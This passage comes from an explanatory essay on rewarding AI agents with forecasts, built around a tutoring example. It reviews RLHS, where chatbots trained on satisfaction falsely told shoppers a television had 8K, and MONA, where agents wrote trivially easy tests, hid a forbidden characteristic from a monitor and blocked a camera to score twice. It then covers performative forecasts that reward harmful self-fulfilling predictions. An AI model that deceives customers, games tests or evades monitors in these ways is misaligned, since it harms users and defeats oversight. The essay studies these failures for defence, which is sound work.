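hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z) when s follows a world model's beliefs, P(s).

The conversation changes what the person does and what they expect to come of it, and both changes affect the foresight value. Only the change in behaviour affects the real outcome. The hindsight value leaves out the change in expectations, provided the world model never sees the conversation.

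For example, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot falsely claims that a certain set has 8K, and the shopper, now 90% convinced, buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas after an honest answer the shopper would have bought nothing, for a value of 0. If a world model gives such sets a 30% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value of the purchase is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the honest answer scores higher. The estimate of −0.4 is still above the true value of −1, but nothing the chatbot tells the shopper can change the 30%.

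This stops the agent from influencing the estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong. If the world model gave the set an 80% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value would be 0.6 and the chatbot would learn to sell it. The chatbot can still seek out the world model's mistakes, as the Doom controller did with the flaws in its simulator, although Liang and colleagues are right that it has no incentive to distort them.

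The paper also works out how far ahead the outcomes must run. With rewards from 0 to 1 and discounting by γ, as in the safe-horizon formula, stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This gives a tutoring developer little reassurance, because the limit shrinks as a result of discounting distant rewards. With weekly steps, the same discounting would give an exam 40 weeks away only 1.5% of its full weight. A developer who cares about the exam result has to run the simulation until the exam.

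### Chatbots that advise customers

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise on products in an online marketplace, on restaurants and on online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had all the details, but the customer had to ask about the features and sometimes the prices. Every customer had an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could choose one option or none.

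A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It compared conversations with two stores' chatbots and chose the more satisfactory service. The team collected 10,000 of these comparisons in each setting and used them to train smaller models as advisers. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer chose without being told how the purchase had turned out. Under partial hindsight, it was first told whether the item it had bought met the requirement.

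The true utility of a conversation lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy something without the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer needs 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one gives a utility of 0.77. The team also rescaled the customers' satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1.

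These are the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, trained with an algorithm called PPO that maximises the output of a learned reward model.

| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose almost to its maximum while true utility fell to an average of −0.71. The only result that scores below zero is buying something without the needed feature, so at least 71% of the customers did this and would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K. The chatbot recommended a $1,010 set and claimed that it had 8K, although the chatbot's information did not specify the resolution.

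Another algorithm, DPO, fits the chatbot to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It did less damage, with a true utility of −0.51. For restaurants and courses, too, immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight raised true utility.

Simulated outcomes reduced misleading advice even when they came from the chatbot's own, much weaker model, which is good evidence that a simulator need not be very accurate to help. But the outcome was easy to simulate, because it depended on whether a listed product had a particular feature. Simulating a pupil's year under an unfamiliar plan is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simply querying a model may not be enough for processes with many stages.

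Training on shopping conversations also affected accuracy on other subjects. Before training, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up answers. Its accuracy was 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight.

### How people rated the advice

The team then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots in ten marketplace scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the team used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

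| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost equal, so developers who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

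The scenarios were artificial, with ready-made replies and no money at stake, so real shoppers might be more careful. They might also take longer to discover a mistake.

Hindsight about only the chosen option, or partial hindsight, can leave other deceptions unpunished. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The customer would have learned that the $950 model had adjustable racks, and would have had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues give this as a failure case and warn that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. Similarly, a simulated pass in tutoring wouldn't show whether the agent had failed to offer a better plan.

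### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends nearly the opposite. It advises developers to reward each step with an overseer's forecast of its usefulness and to keep the step's real consequences out of that forecast. The method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

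In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action a in a state s to maximise

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

usually with a discount on the later rewards. Under MONA it maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval is a forecast that serves as a reward, as in the tutoring loop, although the overseer can be a person. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can tell in advance that the steps are useful.

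The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, concerns which quantities the agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to everything that quantity directly affects. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so an agent can gain by using an early step to make later rewards easier to get. Under MONA, later rewards don't count when the agent chooses its present action, so the paths end at the present state, the immediate reward and the approval.

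But the agent can still influence the approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent keeps an incentive to make a human rater expect good results, and that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The theorem also doesn't rule out a multi-step hack that the agent reaches by accident, if the first step looks good for other reasons.

The agent's performance depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the value of letting some expert take over after it, the agent does at least as well as that expert. This guarantee can be weak. In the three-round card game described earlier, the random players win 37.5% of their games, so the agent that always opens with a heart satisfies the guarantee even though it wins only half of its games.

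### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the two that used a language model, both kinds used the same feedback at each step, but only ordinary training passed the later reward back to the earlier step.

In the first setting, programming, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. For instance, a test might check only that an empty list gives zero, which a program that always returns zero would pass. Such programs earned the agent a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs.

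MONA's success here also depended on the rater. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said on the podcast AXRP that the rater probably rated thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions. Otherwise, easy tests would have earned as much approval as thorough ones, and only the model's existing habits would have favoured thorough ones. The setting was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to prompt the model to program badly so that it had room to improve.

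In the second setting, the agent summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its summary alone. It was supposed to leave out a personal characteristic that would have helped it score well, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to pass the information to itself in ways that the monitor missed. The MONA agent did not, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

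Camera Dropbox, the third setting, is a small grid game. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it records this. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in a second box and score twice, which is a simple form of measurement tampering. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

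The researchers also used this game to test poor forecasts. They based the approval on the value of a policy that behaved as intended, then added increasing amounts of random noise. The MONA agent behaved as intended more consistently when there was less noise. With a lot of noise, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do well, but it blocked the camera again if it planned too far ahead. It could still do the task well without cheating at some planning distance between these extremes.

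That result is useful, but random noise in a small grid is a mild kind of forecast error. The agent could choose from only a few moves at each step, so it could not search thousands of actions for the largest overestimate. The noise was also unrelated to anything the agent said.

### When outcomes get back into the approval

One way to produce approval is to simulate what happens next, which Farquhar and colleagues tried with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let it make the decision, and used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to put the hidden information into the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. The multi-step hack returned even though the agent was still optimising only one step.

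They therefore insist that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. In the safest arrangement on their list, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves only of actions that would help. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to estimate an action's usefulness assuming the agent will carry on. Prediction markets and research teams come further along the list, followed by simulated outcomes. The last option is for the overseer to use real outcomes, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

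A more accurate forecast can be a worse reward. If a prediction market made the forecasts in the loan example, traders might notice that the summaries contain the hidden information and correctly predict high scores. The overseer would see only the high prediction and approve of the summary without learning why the traders expected it to score well.

Filan pressed Lindner on a related objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020. People who judge a first step by imagining its results can be fooled by what they imagine. If an AI system is writing a book, for example, an overseer might read the first paragraph, foresee a bestseller and approve, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda. Lindner accepted that a policy that fools overseers in this way could earn the most approval. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because each small change towards it would also have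 to earn more approval.

Filan pointed out that the danger is greatest when overseers foresee the high reward but not the objectionable way of reaching it. Overseers who don't foresee the reward have no reason to approve the first step, and those who foresee both will reject it. Lindner doubted that human overseers would often be in this position, but agreed that a prediction market could be.

A forecaster trained on exam results is in this position by design, because it predicts whether a pupil will pass but not how.

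### A small test with a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval in the grid game with a learned one. One simple classifier predicted the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it belonged to reward hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
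|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from the original project's released data. The figures for learned approval come from a small pilot in which most configurations had only one run. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath attributes the low rate of intended behaviour mainly to too little training. This could also explain the absence of hacking, since an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it.

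The pilot therefore can't show whether a learned overseer stays safe under longer training. The design is still relevant to forecasters, because the second classifier makes the reward depend on how the agent reaches its result. But the design requires labelled examples of hacking, which a school would have only for tricks someone had already noticed.

### What suits a trained forecaster

The two groups give different advice partly because Liang and colleagues trust the outcome and distrust the forecast, whereas Farquhar and colleagues trust an overseer to judge one small step and distrust the recorded outcome. In Liang and colleagues' marketplace, the chatbot could not change whether a television had 8K, so it could score well after hindsight only by helping the customer to buy something suitable or to buy nothing. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan setting, the recorded outcome rewarded the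 use of forbidden information, so simulating it brought the problem back.

In discussing *RLHS*, Farquhar and colleagues describe sycophancy as a single-step problem and cite their frozen-model experiment as an example of what can go wrong with hindsight. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to keep foresight feedback and address misleading answers by other means, such as tools that help people judge an AI system's work. *RLHS* does not reply to MONA, but its results count against relying on foresight alone. Its chatbots learned to make misleading claims, such as telling a shopper that a television has 8K, from ratings that indicated satisfaction, and such claims require no long plan.

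Both methods have drawbacks. Hindsight simulation needs a world model that is accurate about the outcomes that matter, and it offers no protection when the outcome is a bad measure of success. MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that top players at first thought was a mistake. Filan thinks the loss may be smaller, because commentators came to understand the move fairly quickly and evaluating a move is easier than finding it. He proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to need it.

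MONA changes nothing for an agent that submits a complete plan and receives one forecast, because the agent's training already has only one step. Lindner makes the same point about most RLHF, which optimises a single response. However, treating the whole year as one step does not make the plan easy to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

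The choice matters more if the agent keeps making decisions during the year and receives a new forecast after each one. Suppose the tutoring agent sets a mock exam in the autumn, and the forecaster receives the mark before making its spring forecast. A demanding mock leads to forecasts of 60% in autumn and 65% in spring. An easy one leads to 58% in autumn, but the pupil's excellent mark raises the spring forecast to 80%. An agent trained on the sum of the two forecasts sets the easy mock, because it totals 138 points and the demanding one totals 125. Under MONA, only the autumn forecast counts towards the choice of mock, so the agent sets the demanding one.

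This works only if the autumn forecaster is trained to predict the real exam result. Developers might train it to predict the spring forecast instead, because that arrives months earlier. Easy mocks would then raise the autumn forecast too, and the one-step agent would learn to set them.

MONA does not address plans that come with a persuasive explanation. The idea behind hindsight value is more useful here. Just as the world model should not see the conversation, the forecaster should not see the agent's case for its own plan. Developers could give the forecaster only the topics, their order and the hours of practice. Some explanations contain useful information that this would withhold, such as that a pupil missed a term through illness, but the forecaster could get that fact from the school's own records. Farquhar and colleagues would let an agent explain its action before the overseer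 judges it, but they warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

A forecaster trained on real results also has some protection that the simulated shoppers lacked. If teachers in the records often praised plans that then failed, the forecaster learns to give praise little weight. But it doesn't learn to discount arguments that no teacher used, and an agent may write many of those.

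Developers can measure this influence without waiting a year, unlike most errors in the training loop. They can keep the plan fixed, attach different explanations to it and compare the forecasts. If the explanations add no facts about the pupil or the plan and the forecast still moves by 15 points, the agent can gain those 15 points without improving its teaching.

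## Forecasts that change the outcome

Flattering text can raise a forecast without changing the pupil's chance of passing, whereas a performative forecast changes that chance. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road home from a concert. So many drivers may follow the advice that the road becomes congested and is no longer the fastest.

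In tutoring, forecasts could change outcomes in three ways. People may see a forecast and act on it. Once real pupils have followed the agent's plans, the records developers later use to retrain the forecaster may also change. Finally, if developers reward the forecaster for accuracy on outcomes it can influence, it can earn a better score by making those outcomes more predictable.

None of this can happen during the training run, when only the training algorithm sees the forecasts and no pupil follows the plans. Keeping the forecasts private after the run stops people from reacting to them, but the forecasts still change the records indirectly, because pupils receive plans that the agent learned to write because they had high forecasts. The forecaster could gain from predictability in the same indirect way, but only if developers train or select it using outcomes it helped to bring about.

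### A forecast that pupils believe

Suppose pupils who study hard pass 80% of the time and those who don't pass 20% of the time. The school shows each pupil a forecast f, and the pupil then studies hard with probability f. The true chance of passing is

q = 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.6f.

A forecast is correct if q equals f, which happens only at 0.5. Substituting q into the earlier formula for the expected Brier score gives

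(f − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.2f(1 − f).

| Forecast f (also the agent's reward) | True chance q | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The only correct forecast, 0.5, gets the worst expected Brier score, 0.25 (lower is better). A forecast of 1 is 20 percentage points too high, which adds 0.04 to the score, but it also makes the outcome less random, which lowers the unavoidable part of the score from 0.25 to 0.16. Its total is therefore 0.20. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but such rules guarantee that an accurate forecast has the best expected score only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

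Forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well for accuracy, but the agent's reward is higher at 1 because it equals the forecast. Raising the forecast from 0.5 to 1 doubles the agent's reward and steadily improves the forecaster's score. If the agent finds wording that raises the forecast, and developers judge the forecaster by its scores after the pupils have seen the forecasts, neither model loses reward for the error.

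### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave names to the two kinds of forecast that come apart in this example. Let θ stand for a forecaster's internal settings, D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that result when people use that forecaster, and L(θ, D) for its average loss on data D. A forecaster is performatively optimal if its settings minimise

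L(θ, D(θ)),

so that changing θ changes the data too. It is performatively stable if its settings θ* minimise

L(θ, D(θ*)),

where the data stay fixed at whatever θ* itself produces. Retraining a stable forecaster on its own results would leave it unchanged. In the example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast of 0.5. Suppose the school begins by telling every pupil that their chance of passing is 0.8. Then 68% pass, and the developers retrain the forecaster to predict 0.68. The next year 60.8% pass, then 56.5%, then 53.9%. Each year's retraining removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

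Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly curved and the data respond weakly enough to the forecaster. For the Brier score in this example, "weakly enough" means a slope below 1, and the slope is 0.6. They also bound the distance between the stable and optimal settings. Here the bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, so the theorem does not ensure that the two settings are close when forecasts have this much influence.

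*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) argues for seeking the optimal model directly, because stable models can have a far higher loss than necessary. That makes sense if the loss measures something the developers want to reduce. If it measures only forecasting accuracy, direct optimisation would lead the school to give its pupils forecasts of either 0 or 1.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They want forecasts that people can rely on, and recommend training methods that hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, such as fitting a model to past records. A developer could still undo the benefit by trying several forecasters in different schools and keeping the one with the best score, because in the example a forecaster that always predicted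 1 would score better than the correct one.

When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the distortion is smaller but usually doesn't vanish. In one version of a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of heads is 0.45 + 0.3f, where f is the forecast probability of heads. A forecast of about 0.64 is correct because it leads to a chance of heads of about 0.64. But a forecast of 0.75 scores best, even though it raises the chance of heads to only 0.675. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast among those that give every outcome some chance is almost never correct. In 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

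A different scoring rule can help if there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules that keep the error as small as a developer likes, provided the developer knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. With a rule that tolerates an error of two percentage points, the best-scoring forecast in the tutoring example is 0.55, and the true chance is 0.53. But a small error near 2/3 would then lower the score about 150 times as much as the same error near 1/2, so a model trained this way might forecast badly in the middle of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

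### When no forecast is correct

The forecasts in the tutoring example are partly self-fulfilling, because a higher forecast makes success more likely. A self-defeating forecast makes the outcome it predicts less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital forecasting that a discharged patient will probably be readmitted. The forecast can lead the hospital to arrange follow-up care, which may keep the patient at home.

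Suppose such patients have a 40% chance of returning to hospital without follow-up care and a 10% chance with it, and the hospital gives the care to anyone whose forecast is at least 20%. A forecast of 40% leads to care, which lowers the true risk to 10%, but a forecast of 10% leads to no care, which leaves the true risk at 40%. No forecast is correct, and retraining alternates between 40% and 10% indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example in which the retrained forecast switches between 1 and 0.

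Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct forecasts can exist. For a single probability, if the true chance varies continuously with the forecast, a graph of one against the other must cross the line where they are equal. The hospital's cut-off breaks this continuity, so the argument doesn't apply there. Such cut-offs are common, and Perdomo notes that school counsellors often use one to decide which pupils get extra attention.

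Perdomo shows that randomised forecasts can get round the problem. The hospital could give two-thirds of these patients a forecast of 20% and the rest a forecast just below it. The first group gets care and the second doesn't, so overall

⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 40% = 20%

return, which matches the average forecast. A test that can't separate two almost identical forecasts would find nothing wrong, although a third of the patients have missed out on useful care for no medical reason.

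An efficient method can find forecasts like these, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n forecasts. But the method needs the result of each forecast before making the next, and the forecasts it finds may be uninformative. In Perdomo's extreme case, the true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Randomising between 50% and a very slightly higher forecast passes the calibration test almost perfectly but scores 0.25, the worst possible result. Forecasts of 0% and 100% each score 0.01.

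### Accuracy can favour a bank run

A forecaster can also gain from a predictable world when several correct forecasts exist. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. The 10% and 90% forecasts therefore tie for best of the three, although the bank is probably safe under the first and probably collapses under the second. If the forecast doesn't have to be correct, announcing a 100% chance of a run gets the best score. The actual chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected score is 0.054. No forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe scores better than about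 0.078.

Any process that keeps whichever forecaster scores best after its forecasts are published could select one whose alarming forecasts help cause bank failures, even if it isn't designed to cause them. A forecaster trained only on old records isn't selected this way, although it may still make a harmful correct forecast by accident.

### Separate forecasts for each response

In the hospital example, giving two forecasts instead of one would solve the problem. The risk is 10% with follow-up care and 40% without it, and both figures stay correct whatever the hospital decides. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) develop this idea in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They condition the forecast on everything through which it might affect the outcome. If the outcome then no longer depends on the forecast, they call it forecast-invariant,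 and a correct forecast must exist. They also prove that when a developer knows only which quantities affect which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed only if the forecast and the outcome are separated in this way.

For the pupils who believe their forecasts, the school would forecast 80% for those who study hard and 20% for those who don't. This works only if effort alone explains the results. If a gloomy forecast also makes pupils panic in the exam, it affects the result even among pupils who studied equally hard. Hidden differences between hard-working pupils and the rest would also cause problems. To combine the two forecasts into a single reward for a plan, the developers would also need to know how many pupils will study hard under that plan.

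Even when a correct forecast exists, a scoring rule may not reward it. Suppose half the pupils would pass under one plan and a quarter under another, and the school always uses the plan with the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly predicts 50% and 25%, the school uses the better plan, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead predicts only 20% for the better plan, the school switches to the worse one. The 25% forecast for that plan is correct, and its expected score is about 0.19. The school never tries the better plan, so there are no exam results to check the false forecast against. An agent trained to maximise these forecasts would also learn to write the worse plan.

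Here the harm comes from an underestimate rather than an overestimate. More generally, Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones, ensures correct forecasts across all the ways people might respond, even when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome of any given action. A false forecast can score better than an honest one if the honest forecast leads people to choose an action with unpredictable results and the false one leads them to choose an action with predictable results.

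The first of their two remedies is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. In the example, the forecaster might get 1 point for a pass and a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − squared error). Honest forecasts then earn 0.65 on average and the false ones about 0.41. For this to work, the school must always take the action with the best forecast, and the bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. That is plausible for a choice between operating and not operating, but an agent that writes free text can produce thousands of plans of almost equal value, so the bonus would have to be tiny.

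The other remedy removes the reward for predictability. If n pupils follow the same plan after the same forecast f, and a share r of them pass, the forecaster's penalty is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in the pass rate, so on average the penalty equals (f − q)², the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance of passing. For the pupils who believe their forecasts, the penalty averages 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.04 for a forecast of 0 or 1, so the correct forecast now has the lowest penalty. But the formula needs at least two comparable pupils for each plan, and an agent may write a different plan for every pupil.

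This penalty still doesn't prevent a false forecast about a plan that nobody uses. It removes the gain from the false 20% forecast, but doesn't penalise the forecast itself. Boeken and colleagues get a stronger result under three conditions: every action keeps some chance of being chosen whatever the forecasts, forecast-invariance holds, and there is enough data. A single round of retraining then produces a forecaster that is correct, stable and optimal as measured by the gap between forecast and outcome. They acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

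### Changing the world and learning from it

Once an agent's plans reach pupils, new exam results come from a school that the agent has already changed. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a forecaster trained on such results can be trusted elsewhere. Its main finding is that the more people in the sample change in response to the forecasts, the weaker the guarantee about forecasts for everybody else.

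In the worst case, the sample and the wider population react in opposite ways. Teachers at a trial school might trust the forecasts and make them come true, while teachers elsewhere resent them and set out to prove them wrong. The forecaster would look accurate in the trial and fail when other schools adopted it.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with German employment records. Job centres can use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training, and effective training then changes the outcome. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had different recorded details after 14 days. For a model refitted to the changed records, the researchers calculated that its average loss in the whole population is, with 95% probability, at most 0.3 nats higher than on those records. This is a wide margin, because always forecasting 50% gives an average loss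 of 0.69 nats. The limited sample size accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.3 nats, and the 3% whose details changed account for the other 0.29.

The team also simulated training the people at highest risk among another 41,585 job seekers, assuming that training always led to a job. As the share who received training rose from 1% to 50%, the guarantee became steadily weaker. These figures are upper limits on the model's errors, which could be much smaller. The records don't show that forecasts caused the changes among the 1,816 people. A tutoring agent would probably change far more than 3% of its data, though, since every pupil might follow one of its plans.

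### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Changed records can also make a harmful forecast look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model whose forecasts are used to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10% don't receive it. If stem-cell transplant recipients fall into that group, their survival may worsen because they no longer get the treatment. If ECMO later improves, nobody will find out whether it would help these patients, because none of them receives it.

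Suppose 30% of these patients would now survive with ECMO and 5% without it. A forecast of 5% leads doctors to withhold treatment, and 5% survive. A forecast of 30% leads them to treat, and 30% survive. Both forecasts are correct and stable under retraining. The expected Brier score is 0.0475 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so a hospital that chose its forecaster by accuracy would choose the first, and 25 more of every 100 patients would die than under the second.

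van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, are concerned with exactly this combination. Checking a forecaster's accuracy after deployment is normally good practice, but here the check would approve the harm.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, it doesn't change whether the patient dies. But the record looks the same as it would if treatment could have worked, so a forecaster can't learn from it whether treatment would have saved the patient.

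*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. The first suggestion leaves less data to learn from. The second would provide the missing evidence of how such patients fare when treated, although doctors who ignore a forecast often have a reason that isn't in the records.

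In the Redwood Research post on recursive forecasting, Arun gives an example from AI development. Several AI laboratories ask a forecasting system whether their rivals will keep to cautious release schedules for the next six months. The system predicts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each laboratory concludes that holding back alone would achieve nothing, so it speeds up too, and the forecast comes true largely because they all read it. If a forecast of caution would have kept them cautious, that forecast would also have been correct, so testing for accuracy could not show which forecast the system should have given.

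Arun suggests that one possible remedy is to ask what would happen in a world without the forecaster. The laboratories would then learn what their rivals would probably have done if nobody had reacted to a forecast, although the answer might be wrong about the actual world. Arun also expects the problem to become much harder if the AI acts in the world between forecasts, because it can then help make the forecasts come true.

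### When the change is welcome

One reply is that an agent is supposed to change outcomes. A tutoring plan that changed no pupil's prospects would be useless. Perdomo calls the influence of social predictions "a feature, not a bug", because people make such predictions to improve things. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of American school districts that use forecasts to identify and help pupils who may not graduate. If the help works, the original forecasts will look too pessimistic, which is the result the districts want.

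The reply is right about the plan's effects. If better teaching raises the pass rate from 60% to 70%, V(a) is higher, and a good forecaster should predict the improvement and reward it. But this doesn't mean that every change a forecast causes is good, or that accuracy can be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the readmission forecasts, which turn out wrong because they lead to patients being helped, with forecasts of death that come true because they lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

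They also report a dispute over whether modellers should welcome their forecasts' influence when it leads to better outcomes, or predict people's reactions and correct for them. The researcher Khosrowi finds neither approach satisfactory, because the first can let modellers' values undermine the credibility of their forecasts and the second may sacrifice real benefits.

The case of the pupils who believe their forecasts is hard to judge. Telling all of them that they are certain to pass really does raise the pass rate from 50% to 80%, which many schools would welcome. But the school would be misleading its pupils, because their chance of passing would be 80%, not 100%, and they might stop believing its forecasts once a fifth of them had failed.

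They would also make the comparison between plans unreliable. Suppose a better plan adds 10 percentage points to every pupil's chance of passing, so q = 0.3 + 0.6f. If pupils on the better plan see a forecast of 0.5 and pupils on the ordinary plan see a forecast of 1, 60% of the first group and 80% of the second will pass. A forecaster retrained on these results would rank the ordinary plan 20 points above the better one, and the agent would learn to write the ordinary plan. If the school showed both groups the same forecast, the better plan would lead by 10 points.

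## Accurate forecasts of a measure that can be manipulated

Even when every forecast is exact and changes nobody's behaviour, the agent earns its reward for exam passes and not for understanding. Write U(a) for the share of pupils who would come to understand mathematics under a plan, and g(a) = V(a) − U(a) for the measurement gap between the true pass rate and that share. The agent's reward is then

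f(a) = U(a) + g(a) + e(a).

Better forecasting shrinks only e(a).

Under an honest plan, 70% of pupils come to understand the subject, and the same 70% pass the exam. Under another plan, somebody obtains the exam paper in advance and drills the pupils on the answers, so 95% pass but only 30% understand the subject. A perfect forecaster predicts a 95% pass rate for the leaked-paper plan, so training moves the agent towards it. A worse forecaster whose records contained no leaked papers might have predicted only 60% for that plan, and the agent would then have kept to the honest one.

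Exam results eventually reveal a wrong forecast, because fewer pupils pass than predicted, but not a wrong target. With the leaked paper, 95% of pupils pass, as predicted, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0475, much better than the 0.21 it gets on the honest plan.

### A theft that looks good on camera

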